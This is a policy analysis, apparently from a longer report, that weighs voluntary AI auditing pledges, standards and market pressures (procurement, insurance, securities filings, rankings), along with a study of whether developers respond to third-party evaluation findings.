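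The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

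On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check, which the company writes itself. An auditor hired on the last permitted day has 31 days before the target date for the board's review. That is about enough for the lightest kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which takes a few weeks, but not for the more demanding kind, which takes months. Some boards may therefore review compliance before their auditor has much to report.

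The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or leave a major risk out of the audit, and still say it had met the commitment.

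The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the report. The accord also creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. American consumer protection law does prohibit deceptive claims, so a company might face legal action for advertising an audit it never had, but probably not for quietly hiring a weak auditor.

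The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. They seem to disagree about how much remains to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Two pledges from Paris

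Six weeks later, on November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. The United States took part in the discussions but did not sign, and neither did China (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

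The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and states that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

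Signatories promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders study its contractors' working conditions could argue that refusing is its existing practice. In a firmer passage, signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. How much that adds depends on what standards those authorities adopt.

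The Paris Call goes further than the accord on publication. Its signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. A shared format would help readers compare companies, which they can't do with the energy figures that Google and Mistral now publish. But the text doesn't define "non-sensitive" or appoint anyone to decide what qualifies. When METR assessed Anthropic, most of the best evidence was too sensitive to publish. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

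The Paris Call focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over models. Developers also promise to disclose their models' limitations and "known risks", which could include a failure to serve speakers of some dialects. Like the disclosure duty that Polinsky and Shavell analysed, this promise could discourage testing.

A second pledge from the same week does concern a societal impact. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the company signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum and promised $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children. The money will support tools for measuring risks and opportunities. The charter, which the French presidency published as *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), contains a joint commitment to independent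 research and an annex on evaluation methods and communicating results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings.

Those are better publication terms than METR had at Anthropic, and they cover a subject where a bad result could embarrass the company. The amount is modest; Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would collect at least five times as much from each leading developer. The teams will also need data on how children use chatbots.

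### What standards add

A standard could supply some of the definitions these pledges lack. Of the three best-known efforts, one covers the evaluator's working conditions, one the depth of an audit, and one the certification of a product.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' working conditions, such as access and payment. It contains no tests of AI systems, so a team studying bias or moderators' pay could ask for the same conditions as a team studying cyberattacks. A signatory of the White House accord could write these conditions into its auditor's contract.

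AVERI's frontier auditing scheme grades audits by how deeply the auditor has looked, so that customers can tell how much to trust the result. AVERI designed the scheme for safety and security, but it would also suit evaluations of societal impacts if the levels varied with the question, since a test of dialect needs less access than a study of moderators' pay.

Certification is the closest to a product that a company can buy. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks a service company's controls, such as those over the security and confidentiality of customers' data. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Desai describes a new joint offering from that company and the American accountants' professional body that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 and includes quarterly technical tests of agents.

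The quarterly tests help keep the certificate current when the developer updates the system. However, the company that wants the certificate pays for it, and companies normally show a full SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The public may see a badge on a website without being able to read what the examiner found.

| Scheme | What outsiders examine | Who pays | Does it cover bias, labour or the environment? |
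|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether a company's own safety controls work | The company | It names none of them |
| Paris Call | Mainly misuse and loss of control | Unspecified | It names none of them |
| Charter on AI and children | Effects on children | OpenAI has pledged $2 million | Its subject is children's safety and wellbeing |
| AEF-1 | Nothing itself; it sets conditions for evaluators | Whoever commissions the evaluation | Evaluators could use it for all three |
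| AVERI's audit levels | Safety and security practices | The audited company, unless a law or fund provides the money | No |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Data controls and the behaviour of AI agents | The company seeking certification | Tests of an agent's answers could include bias, but labour and emissions are outside its purpose |

A certificate's scope matters as much as its rigour. Desai warns that customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. A hospital that buys a certified agent might assume the examiner checked how the agent treats patients who write in different dialects, when the examiner checked only whether it leaks their records. The hospital could then be less likely to run its own test.

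### Four kinds of market pressure

Customers, insurers, investors and rankings could each give a developer a commercial reason to commission an evaluation. There is little direct evidence that any of them has led developers to publish more about societal impacts.

#### Procurement

A large buyer can make an evaluation a condition of the sale. A city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could require every bidder to report error rates in the dialects its residents use. No bidder would then have to be the first to disclose its error rates, which removes one of the main reasons developers withhold them. The city could also insist on the right to publish the results, which a private buyer would be less likely to do.

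The evidence that buyers affect disclosure is indirect. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, sell mainly to businesses. But a company can give customers the information they want privately without publishing it, and Writer's release documents were sparse. Buyers also have less reason to ask about harms to other people, such as moderators.

#### Insurance

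Insurers base their prices on the losses they expect, so they have a reason to want good tests. In a hypothetical example, an insurer thinks a company that sells hiring software has a 5% chance of facing a $10 million discrimination claim. Leaving aside its own costs, the insurer charges $500,000, the amount it expects to pay out on average. An independent test could lower the estimated chance to 2% and the price to $200,000, or raise them to 10% and $1 million.

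If the 5% estimate is sound, the probability of a good result must be 0.625, because 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%. The average price after the test is then 0.625 × $200,000 + 0.375 × $1 million, which is $500,000 again. A company that has no idea how its software will do gains nothing on average from the test and has to pay for it. Only companies that expect to pass, or that can cheaply fix any fault the test finds, will volunteer.

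An insurer can push companies to test their systems by refusing to cover those that don't. But the results go to the insurer, which has no reason to publish them, so insurance is more likely to increase testing than disclosure. It also works only for harms that can lead to a legal claim.

#### Investors and securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Unlike the White House accord, this duty is legally binding. Basu, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, which leaked in September, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

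That is a striking thing for a company to tell prospective investors, but the statement warns of a risk without measuring it. A broad statement of risk protects a company against later complaints and doesn't require it to run a test. Securities law also focuses on what matters to investors, which may include lawsuits over users' deaths but seldom includes moderators' pay.

The duty also applies mainly to companies that have gone public or are about to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay also postpones the disclosures that a prospectus would require.

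#### Public rankings

Rankings have the most direct evidence, but it is mixed. Some companies disclosed or pointed to more information when the Transparency Index team showed them their scores, and IBM and Writer improved between 2024 and 2025. But most companies scored in both years received lower scores in 2025, and a smaller share agreed to prepare a report than in 2024, so a low ranking evidently doesn't get every company to respond.

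A ranking also draws attention to what it counts. If it awarded points for reporting moderators' pay or error rates by dialect, companies that care about their position would have a reason to produce those figures, but it would do little to persuade the rest.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

This pressure is of limited use if developers can ignore the findings. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a systematic attempt to find out whether developers respond. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

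From this list, the team identified 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the team looked for a specific, proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to explicitly attribute the response to the finding.

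They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure counts findings with no publicly documented company response, so it probably overstates how often companies do nothing. If a university reports that a chatbot explains how to make a dangerous chemical, and the company then blocks such answers, the case counts as a response only if the company credits the report. A company may keep quiet because crediting outsiders would admit a fault, or because its own staff had already found the problem. If companies had silently fixed the problems in half of the 154 findings without a documented response, the true share with a response would be 57%, not 14%. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before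 the study came out.

People outside the company can't easily tell whether it fixed a problem without announcing it or did nothing. A customer who read the university's report can't know whether the current version is safe, and the evaluators can't learn which kinds of report lead to repairs. The Belfer Center team compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

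The study covers safety hazards, so its figures don't show how developers respond to findings about bias, labour or energy. The response rate could be higher for such findings, because companies can discuss a biased answer openly without helping an attacker. It could also be lower, because developers' safety frameworks seldom commit them to act on these problems. The responses would also be hard to classify. For example, Microsoft replied to the test of election answers by saying it had improved Copilot. That is a public response, but it would probably not count as specific unless the company described the change.

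### Two readings of voluntary schemes

Supporters of voluntary schemes can point to cases in which law followed practice. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A year later California passed SB 53, which required the largest developers to do so. The White House accord could similarly establish auditing as a practice before the law requires it. If six companies hire auditors by the end of December, those auditors will have a year of experience before the first Illinois audits begin, which weakens the objection that Illinois has required audits when no profession exists to perform them. Companies will also have learned which records auditors need and how to protect confidential ones.

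Critics can answer that a law built on a voluntary scheme may keep the scheme's gaps. The Seoul frameworks dealt with severe risks, and the companies largely decided what went into them. The same is true of the frameworks that California and Illinois now require. A voluntary scheme can also make a law seem unnecessary. Trump presented the accord as a way for the industry to govern itself while Congress was considering whether to suspend state laws on AI development. If a legislator proposes to choose an external auditor for a company, the company can reply that it already has one.

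The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* offers a way to judge between these readings. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people.

The accord does best on the first point. Models that break into other organisations' systems are a serious danger, and the signatories have agreed to monitor for this. But because the auditor only checks whether the controls work as intended, a risk can go unnoticed if the company has no control for it. The accord does badly on the second point, since far more people ask a chatbot about their health, job or vote than will ever encounter a rogue model, and nobody has to assess how well the chatbot serves them. How it does on the third point depends on what the companies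 choose to release. A confidential report to the board may help a company find its faults, but customers will see only the company's claim that it was audited.

The Paris Call has the same weakness on everyday harms, but its promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings could make it more useful to the public if signatories interpret that term broadly. SOC 2 and AIUC-1 protect the businesses that buy AI systems better than the people those businesses use them on. The charter on children comes closest to meeting the second and third points, because it deals with a harm to ordinary users and reportedly leaves the conclusions to the researchers. However, it covers only children, and the teams have not yet published a result that tests those terms.

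The case for letting voluntary practice come first is therefore stronger for safety than for most societal impacts. Auditors who spend 2027 checking controls against hacking will learn to read a developer's records, interview its staff and argue over redactions, which would also help them audit moderators' pay. But they won't learn which dialects to include in a test, because their work won't have required it.

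The signatories could change that without a law. The accord sets a minimum scope for the audit, and companies can add to it. A company hiring its auditor in December could include a test of error rates by dialect and a review of its contractors' pay records. It could also adopt the AEF-1 conditions and commit to publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work and any problem still unresolved after 90 days.
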